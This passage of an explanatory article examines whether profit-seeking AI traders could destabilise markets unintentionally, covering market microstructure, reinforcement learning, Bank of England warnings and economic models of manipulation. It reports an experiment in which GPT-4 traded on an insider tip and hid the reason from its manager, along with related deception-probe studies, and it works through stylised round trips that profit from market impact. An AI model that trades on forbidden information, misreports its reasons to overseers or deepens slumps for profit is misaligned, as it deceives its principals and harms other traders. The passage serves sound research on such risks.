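# Whether profit-seeking AI could destabilise financial and commodity markets without malicious intent

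## How exchanges set prices and what AI traders are

Profit-seeking AI traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares, bonds, futures or electricity to earn as much as they can, usually within the law and set limits on risk. Economists and central banks have asked whether such programs could destabilise a market even if nobody who built or ran them intended it. Destabilising a market here means causing price swings, or a shortage of willing buyers and sellers, that news does not explain and that spread beyond the traders involved. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Firms using advanced AI could end up holding similar positions and then react alike in a crisis, making it worse.

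### The order book

An exchange is a marketplace with fixed rules for matching buyers and sellers. Most electronic exchanges do this with an order book, a running list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The order book below is an invented example for a wheat futures contract. Each contract commits the seller to deliver 5,000 bushels of wheat on a later date, and the buyer to pay for them, at a price they agree today.

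| Price per bushel | Buy orders (contracts) | Sell orders (contracts) |
|---|---|---|
| $6.05 | | 80 |
| $6.03 | | 50 |
| $6.02 | | 30 |
| $6.01 | | 20 |
| $5.99 | 25 | |
| $5.98 | 40 | |
| $5.96 | 60 | |

The bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, here $5.99. The ask is the lowest price any seller will take, here $6.01. The two-cent difference is the bid-ask spread, and "the price" often means the midpoint, $6.00. Someone who buys ten contracts at once pays $6.01 each, and the bid and ask don't change. The exchange fills the cheapest sell orders first and, at any one price, the oldest first. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, calls this rule price-time priority and traces how electronic books like this one replaced the trading floor.

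If a buyer now orders 90 contracts for immediate purchase, the order takes all 20 at $6.01, all 30 at $6.02 and 40 of the 50 at $6.03. The buyer pays about $6.022 a bushel on average, or $10,000 more for the 450,000 bushels than at the earlier midpoint price. The cheapest remaining sell order is at $6.03, so the midpoint has risen to $6.01, even though nothing has happened to the wheat itself. Economists call this change market impact, meaning the part of a price move that a trader's own orders cause.

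How far the price moves depends on liquidity, the amount that people can buy or sell quickly without shifting the price much. Suppose the sellers had cancelled half of every order before the 90-contract purchase arrived. The purchase would then use up every sell order at all four price levels, at an average of $6.035 a bushel. Sellers can cancel at any time, so a book that looks deep can be shallow by the time a large order arrives.

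Whether the higher price lasts depends on why other traders think the buyer bought. If they think the buyer simply needed wheat, new sellers come in and the price drifts back towards $6.00. If they suspect that the buyer knows something they don't, they raise their own prices and the increase lasts.

### Who trades, and who uses the price

Hedgers trade to get rid of a risk they already have. A farmer who expects to harvest 50,000 bushels of wheat can sell ten futures contracts in spring at $5.99 a bushel. If wheat has dropped to $5.20 by harvest, she gets 79 cents a bushel less for her grain than she had hoped, but she makes 79 cents a bushel on the futures, or $39,500 in all. If the price had risen instead, she would have given up the gain. The buyer may be a flour mill worried that wheat will become more expensive, or a speculator, who neither grows nor mills wheat and trades because they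 think the price is wrong.

Market makers post both buy and sell orders and earn the spread, which is the difference between the two prices. Buying one wheat contract at $5.99 a bushel and selling it at $6.01 earns $100. Market makers lose money, however, when they trade with customers who know more than they do. Suppose a drought has made wheat worth $6.20 and only a few people have noticed. A market maker who sells to one of them at $6.01 loses 19 cents a bushel. When there is no such news and wheat is worth $6.00, selling to an ordinary customer at $6.01 earns one cent a bushel. The market maker therefore breaks even if one customer in twenty has such inside knowledge, and has to charge more than $6.01 if the proportion is higher. Aldridge traces this explanation of the spread to a 1985 model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. It also explains why market makers may widen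 their spreads or leave the market when they suddenly cannot tell who they are trading with.

Then there are noise traders, whose reasons have nothing to do with what the asset is worth. A pension fund selling to pay its pensioners is one, and so is a hobbyist with a hunch. They matter more than their name suggests. In a model that Albert Kyle published, also in 1985, a well-informed speculator hides among the noise traders, and the market maker sees only everyone's orders added together. The market maker moves the price in proportion to that total:

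price change = λ × net buying

A larger λ (lambda) means a less liquid market. In the wheat example, 90 contracts moved the midpoint by one cent, so λ was about 0.011 cents per contract. Simulations of AI trading often start with a similar set of participants. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes experiments that keep the noise traders and the market maker but replace the speculators with learning programs.

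The few people who know about the drought buy wheat, pushing the price towards $6.20. A baker who has never seen the fields can now tell from the price that wheat is scarce. This is price discovery, in which trading combines scattered information about what something is worth into one public price. Many people who never place an order also use these prices. Farmers use futures prices to decide what to sow and whether to store a crop, and a bank that lends against stored grain uses them to value the grain. A power company compares gas and electricity prices for next winter before it buys fuel or offers its customers a fixed tariff.

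An exchange can work tolerably well even if its traders are not clever. Aldridge cites a 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random, constrained only by a ban on loss-making trades. The market still realised nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as it did with human traders. This suggests that good rules help a market work well, though the experiment included no hidden news or panic.

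### Three kinds of machine trader

A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a person wrote. The buyer of 90 contracts might use one that buys ten every five minutes, which gives sellers time to return and reduces the market impact. Other algorithms post quotes or compare prices on two exchanges. According to Aldridge, high-frequency trading firms, which act in fractions of a second, had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s, and early studies found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads.

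These systems often use machine learning without being controlled by it. The Bank of England reports that firms trading by rule in very liquid markets already improve their forecasts with established techniques such as decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions learned from past data. People still decide how the program acts on a forecast.

Reinforcement learning removes that last human decision. The programmer supplies a reward, usually the trading program's profit, and the program learns a strategy by trial and error, repeating what was rewarded. Goldstein considers this the real break with earlier algorithmic trading, because the program may find a strategy that no human involved would have thought of.

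Much of the research uses a simple version, Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation (the "state") and a column for each action. Each entry, a Q-value, is its current estimate of how much that action will earn in that situation, counting later profits too. An invented example, in dollars:

| State | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price just rose | 4.0 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
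| Price just fell | −2.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

After every action the program corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × best Q(s′)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the resulting profit or loss, and s′ is the program's next state. "Best Q(s′)" is the highest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much weight new experience gets relative to old, and γ (gamma) sets how much later profits count relative to immediate ones.

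In an example where α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the program buys just after the price has risen, then loses $2 as the price falls. The highest entry in the "just fell" row is 5.0, so the term in square brackets is −2 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 2.5. The entry for buying after a rise goes from 4.0 to 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 3.85. The entry falls only slightly after one loss but would keep falling over a long run of losses.

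The program must also choose between exploiting (taking the action with the highest entry) and exploring (trying another action to test its result). A common method is to explore at random with some small probability. A program that explores too little may drop a good action after one unlucky result, while one that explores too much keeps making trades with low estimated values. Goldstein explains that the rate of exploration generally falls over time, as the estimates become more reliable. Real markets have far too many states for a table, so practical systems tend to estimate the values with a neural network.

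With the table above, the program buys after a rise and sells after a fall, which economists call positive-feedback trading. The program learned this rule from its rewards; nobody wrote it. The profit objective enters the formula only through r, so if r counts only the program's own earnings, the table does not record other traders' losses.

LLM agents, another kind of AI trader, run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can plan and act. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes agents that read market data, write up the case for an investment, decide how much to buy and place the order, sometimes with real money. Some designs imitate a trading firm, with separate analyst, trader and risk-manager roles that debate before trading. Developers have also begun to tune language models by reinforcement learning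 on trading profits, so some LLM agents are also reinforcement learners.

Ren and colleagues list several ways these agents differ from conventional algorithms. No one has written down the logic behind an agent's decisions, and the explanation it gives may not match what produced the trade. An agent can keep beliefs in memory from one session to the next. It may make different decisions from identical inputs, and the supplier may update the underlying model between runs. The agents' trading skill is also easy to overestimate, because a language model tested on past prices may have been trained on data that shows what happened next. In *Profit Mirage*, a study that Ren and colleagues review, the agents' Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) fell by 51 to 62 per cent for periods after the models' training data ended.

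The kind of program that trades in a market can affect how the market behaves. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had Q-learners and LLM agents decide whether to withdraw their money from the same simulated investment fund. The Q-learners all withdrew, even when economic conditions were strong. The LLM agents kept their money in the fund when conditions were strong, but their decisions became hard to predict when conditions were middling.

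### How much trading AI does in late 2026

Anand and colleagues write that "algorithmic trading based on machine learning" makes up 60–70 per cent of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets, citing a 2025 report by Thierry Foucault and others. That figure is more plausible for algorithmic trading of every kind, including programs that follow fixed rules. In April 2025 the Bank of England judged that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread use. Goldstein notes that no data are available on which market players rely on which algorithms, so it is hard to see how anyone could have measured the machine-learning share. The Bank also cited an International Monetary Fund finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms relate to AI, though patents are better evidence of what firms are developing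 than of what they are using.

Surveys of firms give a clearer view of autonomy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published their fourth, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. As DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports, 196 firms replied and 105 of them answered the full set of questions, including those on agents:

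| What firms reported about AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Use them to support human decisions | 80% |
| Let them act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Require human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Give them broad autonomy | 2% |

No more than 9 per cent of the firms expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting their plans for the coming year. The firms included banks and insurers as well as investment firms. These are shares of firms, not of trading, and one big market maker could account for more trading than dozens of insurers that hardly trade.

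Some of the largest traders, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, still do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February and March 2026, and InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* reports that 55 per cent had built AI into at least one investment process but had stopped well short of giving it real autonomy. Even this figure may overstate adoption, because firms disagree about what counts as an agent. Alexander and Xiao's *An agentic bank?* (2026) advises taking claims of adoption "with a pinch of salt" for that reason.

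In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), human traders say the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships will keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious interest in that forecast. Bots already trade on cryptocurrency exchanges. Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto analytics company Nansen, says in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) that he expects trading through agents to be the norm there by 2028.

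## The argument, and how it differs from misuse and malfunction

The argument that AI traders could destabilise a market without anyone meaning them to has five premises:

1. AI systems with a profit objective, meaning an instruction or reward to earn as much as they can from trading, will trade on a large scale and with real autonomy.
2. Some strategies that are lawful, or whose legal status is unclear, earn money by harming the market.
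3. Capable learning systems will find those strategies without anyone telling them to.
4. Competition and existing rules will not get rid of the strategies.
5. The resulting harm will be large enough to destabilise the market.

If any of these is false, the argument fails, although weaker concerns may still hold. For example, AI traders might learn to overcharge their customers slightly without causing a crash.

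### Who has made the argument

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist, and Uday Rajan, a finance professor, made an early version of the argument in *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents* (2017). Their running example was arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. They argued that more competent trading agents would take the initiative in more of the process, and that the legal and ethical limits on them needed to be clearer. A simple arbitrage program waits for a price gap to open between two exchanges, but a more capable one might also work out how to create the gap.

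In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), the economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI may calm markets or destabilise them, depending on the goals people give it and how severe the shock is. When a shock hits, each bank or fund has to choose between carrying on as normal and pulling its money out. Pulling out early is the safer choice if others are about to do the same. AI systems can make that choice very fast, so Danielsson and Uthemann expect that a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, even if no firm breaks the law. That would leave central banks little time to step in.

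Jonathan Hall's speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) described two imaginary neural networks that trade. Hall, a former trader, sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, but he gave only his own views in the speech. The first network, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth and buys when the price is below that estimate. Hall's main worry was that many firms would end up with near-copies of Val, which would all react alike to a surprise.

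The other network, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do next. If an asset is already cheap but more selling looks likely, Flo sells too, pushing the price further from what the asset is worth. Flo trains alongside other learning programs, and Hall suggested that it might learn that it earns most when the market is unstable. It would then have an incentive to make any shock worse, and this might not show on an ordinary day. Hall pointed out that human traders already have the same incentive, which is one reason rules against market abuse exist.

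The Bank of England committee made a similar point in an April 2025 report, writing that advanced models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. It added that collusion or manipulation could emerge without the human manager intending or noticing it. The Bank presented this as a scenario and gave no example of it happening.

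In a hypothetical example, a program trades bond futures for a fund. Each day it can sell slowly or sell the same amount fast, which costs an extra $20,000 in market impact and raises the chance of a sudden slump that day from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. In a slump, the program earns $2 million by buying cheaply from funds that are short of cash. The extra two percentage points are worth $40,000 a day on average, so selling fast earns $20,000 a day more than selling slowly. If other traders lose $50 million in each slump, selling fast costs them an average of $1 million a day, but the program's reward does not include their losses. Every sale is genuine, and the program can have this incentive even if nobody at the fund has ever thought about causing a slump.

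Officials have since become more worried, though mostly about future risks. Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Committee later criticised the Bank for a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was running scenario analyses and simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

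Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech in June called *Agents of change*. She said that investors still used AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of agents that can carry out tasks by themselves could grow quickly, as 华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘* reports.

Hall returned to the topic on 11 November 2026, at a workshop on quantitative finance. The Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists the talk as *Principals and Agents*. In economics, a principal has an agent act for them, and the usual problem is that their interests differ. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). He had raised all three concerns in his 2024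 speech.

Two weeks later, the Bank of England wrote in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when they interact. It linked this difficulty mainly to cyber attacks and operational failures. The committee also considered how agents at different institutions might affect markets if they responded to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

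### What would refute each premise

Autonomous trading is still rare, but that doesn't refute the premise about autonomy and scale, which is a forecast. Stronger evidence against it would be a long period in which capable trading agents were cheap but firms still left people or fixed rules in charge of their orders. This could well happen, because a firm that runs an unpredictable model risks its own money. Hall cited a survey by the AFM, the Dutch market regulator, which found that trading firms mostly used plain statistical methods such as linear regression. The Bank of England reported that no single technique, old or new, generally did better than the others, and that many markets had too little good data to train an autonomous trader.

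Economists could refute the premise that harmful strategies can be profitable by showing that moving a price always costs more than it later earns. In the bond example, selling fast loses money if it raises the chance of a slump by less than one percentage point. Convictions for manipulation suggest that some people profit from disturbing markets, but many of those convicted lied or placed fake orders, and strategies that work without deception may be much rarer.

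Whether AI systems would find such strategies by themselves depends partly on how much they can learn from experience. The bond program would struggle to learn from live trading alone. By a standard statistical test, it would need about 760 days of selling slowly and another 760 of selling fast to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent one. That is six years of trading, and the market would probably have changed by then. A simulator can simulate millions of days overnight, but the program will learn the strategy only if the simulated market slumps in response to its orders. A language model might find it sooner, because its training text includes accounts of past panics and how people profited from them. If capable programs trained only on profit kept settling on harmless strategies in simulated markets where harmful ones paid well, that would cast serious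 doubt on the premise.

Competition could remove the profit. If rival funds expected slumps and kept cash ready to buy, prices would fall less and the program would earn less than $2 million each time. If it earned less than $1 million, selling fast would no longer be profitable. But rivals could also copy the strategy and sell fast themselves, making slumps more common. Evidence that harmful strategies soon disappear, or that exchanges and regulators usually stop them, would count heavily against the premise that they persist.

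Even a strategy that lasts might do little damage. A price dip that lasts seconds and costs a few trading firms some money does not destabilise a market in the sense used here. If markets with a lot of AI trading fared no worse in shocks than similar markets with little, that would be good evidence against serious harm. The Bank gives two reasons why they might. AI could help firms manage their risks, so a fall in prices would force fewer firms to sell. Investment managers could also use it to tailor portfolios to each client, which would make investors' holdings less alike.

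### Four sources of harm

AI trading can do harm in at least four ways, which differ in what the owner wants and what the system does.

| Source of harm | What the owner wants | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | To cheat or harm someone | What the owner asks |
| Malfunction | Lawful profit | Fails to do what its builders designed it to do |
| Knowing breach | Lawful profit | Breaks a law that its own reasoning acknowledges |
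| Faithful pursuit | Lawful profit | What the owner asks, at other people's expense |

The five premises are about faithful pursuit. A breach is "knowing" here if the system's written reasoning, or other evidence from inside it, marks the action as forbidden before the system takes it. A Q-learning program's table contains nothing about the law, so the program cannot commit a knowing breach.

Hall makes a similar distinction between model failure, where a model doesn't do what people asked, and model misspecification, where it does what they asked but the request turns out to have been a mistake. His example of failure is an image-recognition program that labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon with great confidence after researchers made changes too small for people to see. A trading network could fail in the same way if a tiny change in prices flipped its signal from "buy" to "strong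 sell". His example of misspecification is a well-known thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the world's resources making them.

Better engineering helps with the panda problem but could make the paperclip problem worse, because a more capable Flo would discover sooner that it can profit from instability.

People often confuse malfunction with harm caused by an agent that is working as its owner intended. According to 华尔街见闻, Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility, especially if their goals drifted away from the original goals or from those of public policy. The first kind of drift is a malfunction, but an agent that acts against public policy may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

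### Hard cases

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest market makers in US shares, started using new trading software, but a technician had not copied it to one of the eight servers that needed it. On that server, a setting meant for the new software switched on old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares it had already traded. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million. In 75 of those stocks, Knight accounted for over a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent.

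This was a malfunction, and the code involved no machine learning. Knight bore the loss itself, needed emergency funding within days, and merged with a rival the following year. Firms therefore have a strong reason to prevent this kind of accident, but much less reason to stop an AI from faithfully pursuing profit, because that makes them money.

Whether a pump-and-dump scheme run by a bot counts as misuse depends on what the bot's owner intended. Suppose someone buys a little-traded cryptocurrency, sets a bot to post false good news about it and place eye-catching buy orders, and then sells to the buyers this attracts. This is misuse, however advanced the bot, because the bot works as designed and its owner wants to cheat people. Now suppose a fund tells an LLM agent only to make money from the same coin, and the agent comes up with the false posts by itself. If the agent describes the posts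 as fraud in its reasoning, this is a knowing breach. If its reasoning contains nothing of the kind, the case is closest to faithful pursuit, since the fund asked for profit and didn't mention honesty. The trades and the victims' losses could be identical in all three cases, so price data alone would not show which had happened.

The best-known example of a knowing breach comes from a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* describes how they had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, manage a portfolio for an invented firm in a simulated market. A manager warned the model that the firm was struggling and needed better results, but it searched for good trades and found none. Then a colleague passed on a secret tip about a coming merger.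 GPT-4 had information that trading on such tips was illegal and that the manager would not approve. It made the trade in about three-quarters of the runs, and usually hid the real reason when it reported to the manager.

In its private notes, the model sometimes weighed the risk of breaking the rules against the firm's need for money, so "malfunction" describes its behaviour poorly. It was not faithfully pursuing the firm's goal either, because the firm had prohibited what it did. However, the researchers designed the situation to pressure the model, and how often it broke the rules changed when they altered the instructions. The experiment also had only one trader, whose trades did not affect prices, so it provides little evidence about whether a market would become unstable.

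GPT-4 is now an old model, but later experiments found similar behaviour in others. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo researchers reused the insider-trading scenario with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained simple detectors on the model's internal activity. Across their tests, these caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers when set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The researchers still thought the detectors too weak to rely on as a defence. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), by Claudia Biancotti and colleagues, had various models play the head of a financial company who could use customers' money to pay the company's debts. Some models were far more willing to do so than others, and they generally responded to expected profits and to regulation in the direction that economic theory predicts.

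The hardest case is an owner who suspects harm and does not investigate. A fund manager notices that her program makes most of its money during sudden price falls. A colleague offers to test whether the program's own selling deepens those falls, but she declines because the results are good. The program still pursues a lawful objective, and nobody has changed its code. The manager doesn't want the harm, so this is not misuse as defined above, but she has chosen not to find out whether her program is causing it. A law that punished only those who knew of the harm would reward her for staying ignorant. Hall takes a stricter view, holding that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for any problem that the difference between them causes.

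### What the distinction changes in practice

Many of the usual defences against misuse target people with bad intentions. AI companies and brokers can vet their customers, investigators can search messages for a motive, and courts can imprison fraudsters. These defences do little about the fund in the bond example. It would pass any vetting, its messages would contain nothing incriminating, and nobody there is considering a crime that the threat of prison could deter.

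Penalties can still work if they apply regardless of motive. Fines would cancel out the program's gain if they averaged more than $20,000 for each day of fast selling. If regulators caught one such day in a thousand, each fine would have to exceed $20 million. The program would learn nothing from a fine imposed two years later unless a programmer built the expected cost into its reward. But the fund's managers can read about the fine in advance and restrict the program, so Hall strongly emphasises holding managers responsible for what their algorithms do. How far the law holds them responsible when nobody intended harm varies by country and type of offence.

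Hall also suggests training trading systems on the regulators' rule book and testing them in simulated markets alongside other learning programs. The tests should look for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks and check whether a system follows the rules for their own sake or only when it might get caught, which was the problem with GPT-4. Firms should repeat the tests because a system that keeps learning may change. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector* says Hall considers finance an obvious place to try out methods of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Finance already has detailed rules for human traders, and the conflict between profit and the public good is easy to see. But a rule book helps only with conduct it covers, and the bond program might comply with every rule and still make slumps more likely.

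Some safeguards need no information about motive. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank to study whether AI agents would herd. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* reports that they are considering emergency kill switches and circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast. These measures could limit the damage from both a malfunction such as Knight's and the faithful pursuit of profit. But they act only after something has visibly gone wrong, and selling fast would still be profitable the next day. Having a person approve every order would catch some problems earlier, but Breeden thinks it unrealistic to rely on this for everything agents do, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

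### A fall in AI shares is a different risk

Warnings about AI and financial stability often concern a different risk, that investors have paid or lent too much to AI companies. In October 2026 Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, warned that the AI boom could bring market shocks. According to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026), the Bank put AI debt issued that year at about $450 billion. In its November report, the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread to others.

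Those risks would exist even if people placed every order by hand. Investors might decide that AI companies will earn less than they hoped, and lenders might lose money on data centres that bring in too little revenue. Prices would then fall because of news about AI companies.

The two risks could combine if trading programs made a fall in AI shares worse. To blame the programs, investigators would need evidence that prices fell further or faster than they would have with other traders in their place. That is difficult to show, because people amplify shocks too. In 1998, for example, the hedge fund LTCM almost collapsed after Russia's financial crisis. Many other funds and banks had been hiring mathematicians to make the same kinds of trade.

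## Whether a trader can profit by pushing prices away from value

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman, defending floating exchange rates, argued that speculators who make prices less stable will generally lose money. *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research, 2010) recounts his reasoning that speculators would have to buy when a price is high and sell when it is low to destabilise it.

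Suppose wheat costs $5 a bushel after the harvest and $7 in spring. A speculator who buys in autumn and sells in spring might raise the autumn price to $5.50 and lower the spring price to $6.50. She would earn $1 a bushel before storage costs, and the seasonal swing would shrink from $2 to $1. If she bought in spring and sold in autumn, she would widen the swing and lose money. If Friedman was right, a program trained to make a profit should learn to steady prices, and one that destabilises them should soon run out of money.

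### Buying what is about to rise

Oliver Hart and David Kreps replied in *Price Destabilizing Speculation* (1986) that speculators buy when they expect the price to rise, which may not be when it is low. Their argument holds even if everyone is rational and has the same information.

In an invented example, wheat costs $5 this year. Next year it will cost $9 if there is a drought, which has a one-in-four chance, and $5 otherwise. Speculators buy some wheat to store, which raises this year's price to $5.40. When they sell it next year, they lower the price by 40 cents, to $8.60 after a drought or $4.60 otherwise. They sell for $5.60 on average and make 20 cents a bushel before storage costs. But the average size of the price change from one year to the next has gone up from $1 to $1.40. The stored wheat helps if the drought comes, but three times out of four the speculators have moved the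 price up and then down without easing any shortage.

Other economists have found that the answer depends on the kind of shock. In *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, Ljungqvist (1993) gave an example in which changes in money supply growth persist, and currency speculators make exchange rates more volatile by buying strong currencies and selling weak ones. In a second example, the changes are brief, and speculators steady exchange rates by buying weak currencies that they expect to recover, as Friedman would have predicted.

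Friedman's argument works best for speculators who buy from producers and sell to consumers. The Tokyo Foundation's *An Inconvenient Truth about Financial Markets* (2010) points out that speculators also trade with each other, and then have to outguess each other. Hall's imaginary network "Flo" does this by predicting other traders' next moves.

### Buying early to draw in trend followers

*Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) adds positive-feedback traders, who follow price trends and are easy to exploit. The model also has informed speculators, who hear news early, and passive investors, who compare the price with their estimate of the asset's value but hear the news one period late.

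Arnold and Brunner (2012) restate the model in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* in a form that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose an asset is worth $100 and good news adds $10. Once all the speculators and passive investors have heard the news, together they sell one unit for every dollar the price is above $110. Feedback traders buy half a unit for every dollar the price rose in the previous period.

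- **Period 0.** Nobody has heard any news, and the price is $100.
- **Period 1.** The speculators hear the news. They know that feedback traders will follow any rise, so they bid the price up to $120, which is more than the asset is worth. Passive investors, who still think it is worth $100, sell to them.
- **Period 2.** Feedback traders respond to the $20 rise by buying ten units. Everyone else now knows that the asset is worth about $110, and they supply those ten units by selling short, which means selling units they have borrowed. The price stays at $120.
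- **Period 3.** The asset pays out $110 on average. The feedback traders lose about $10 on each unit, or $100 in all.

The general formula for the price in periods 1 and 2 is:

price = old value + news × α / (α − β)

Here α is how many units the other traders sell for each dollar of overpricing, and β is how many the feedback traders buy for each dollar of past rise. In the example, 100 + 10 × 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 120. The overshoot grows without limit as β approaches α. The final payout is uncertain, so short sellers want a reward for the risk and do not push the price down to $110.

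Without speculators, the price doesn't move in period 1, so the feedback traders have no rise to follow. The price goes to $110 in period 2, when the passive investors hear the news. The speculators therefore double the price's response to the news, and they make money, contrary to Friedman. Their profit is small because competition among them takes the price to $120 at once. They gain nothing on the units they buy and resell at that price, and earn only from selling short. If they make up a fifth of the traders on their side of the market, they get $20 of the feedback traders' $100, and the passive investors get the rest.

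The result is also fragile. Arnold and Brunner added one more trading period before the payout, with no further news, and had the feedback traders react only to the latest price change. With the same numbers as before, the prices are:

| Period | Original, with speculators | Original, without | Extra period, with speculators | Extra period, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
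| 1 | $120 | $100 | $110 | $100 |
| 2 | $120 | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| 3 | (payout) | (payout) | $110 | $115 |
| Average payout | $110 | $110 | $110 | $110 |

In the longer version, the speculators can sell to the feedback traders in period 2 and buy back in period 3, before the risky payout. They need no reward for doing this, so the price never passes $110. Without the speculators, the feedback traders respond in period 3 to the rise in period 2 and push the price to $115. Arnold and Brunner also found that if feedback traders react equally to all past rises, the price gradually rises towards $120 even without speculators, given enough time.

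A profit objective can therefore lead informed traders either to amplify or to dampen price moves, and a small change in timing can determine which they do. A program that learned to trade in one of these markets could have the wrong strategy for the other.

### Profiting from one's own market impact

De Long's speculators have real news, but a program with no information about the asset might still make money from the way its own orders move the price. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) worked out when this is possible. A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no holdings. If a round trip makes money on average purely through its own market impact, economists call the opportunity dynamic arbitrage. Huberman and Stanzl call the round trip a price manipulation, although that term has a different legal meaning.

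They divide market impact into a temporary part, which affects only the order that causes it, and a lasting part, which also changes the price for every later order. A simple version for a purchase of size v is:

price paid per unit = old price + κ × v

new price = old price + θ × v^δ

For a sale, the plus signs become minus signs. The exponent δ (delta) determines how the lasting impact grows with the size of the order. If δ is 1, an order four times as large moves the price four times as far. If δ is 0.5, it moves the price only twice as far, because the square root of 4 is 2.

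Suppose the price starts at 100, θ is 1 and κ is 0.5. A trader buys one unit in each of eight periods, then sells four units in each of two more. Buying the first unit costs 100.5 and raises the price to 101, buying the second costs 101.5, and so on up to 107.5 for the eighth. The eight purchases cost 832 and take the price to 108. The trader then sells the first four units at 106 each, because the temporary cost is 0.5 × 4 = 2 per unit.

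| Orders | Lasting impact equals order size | Lasting impact equals its square root |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 unit, eight times | Pays 832; price rises to 108 | Pays 832; price rises to 108 |
| Sell 4 units | Receives 424; price falls to 104 | Receives 424; price falls to 106 |
| Sell 4 units | Receives 408; price falls to 100 | Receives 416; price falls to 104 |
| Profit | 0 | 8 |

With square-root impact, eight small purchases raise the price by 8 and two large sales lower it by only 4. The trader makes 8 at the expense of whoever took the other side, and leaves the price at 104 although there has been no news. The trader can also make 8 with eight small sales followed by two large purchases, which leave the price at 96. The profit depends on low trading costs and would disappear if κ were above 0.7.

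Huberman and Stanzl proved that this is a general problem. If lasting impact has the same shape at all times, only a linear shape (δ = 1) rules out profitable round trips, though temporary impact can have a more complicated shape. They also showed that uninformed traders cannot profit from manipulation in Albert Kyle's model, described earlier, where the price moves in proportion to net buying.

Even when price impact is proportional to order size, a trader may be able to profit by pushing the price if liquidity changes over time. In one example, the price starts at 10. Each unit bought raises it by 1 in the first two periods, but orders don't move it in the third. A trader who buys two units at 12 and two more at 14 can then sell all four at 14, for a profit of 4. A program could learn to buy when few people are trading and sell when the market is busy. Buying in the busy market and selling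 in the thin one would not work, because the sales would push the price down more than the purchases had pushed it up.

### What programs have learned by themselves

Researchers have trained individual programs in simulated markets to see whether they find strategies like these. The experiments differ in how much of the strategy the researchers built in.

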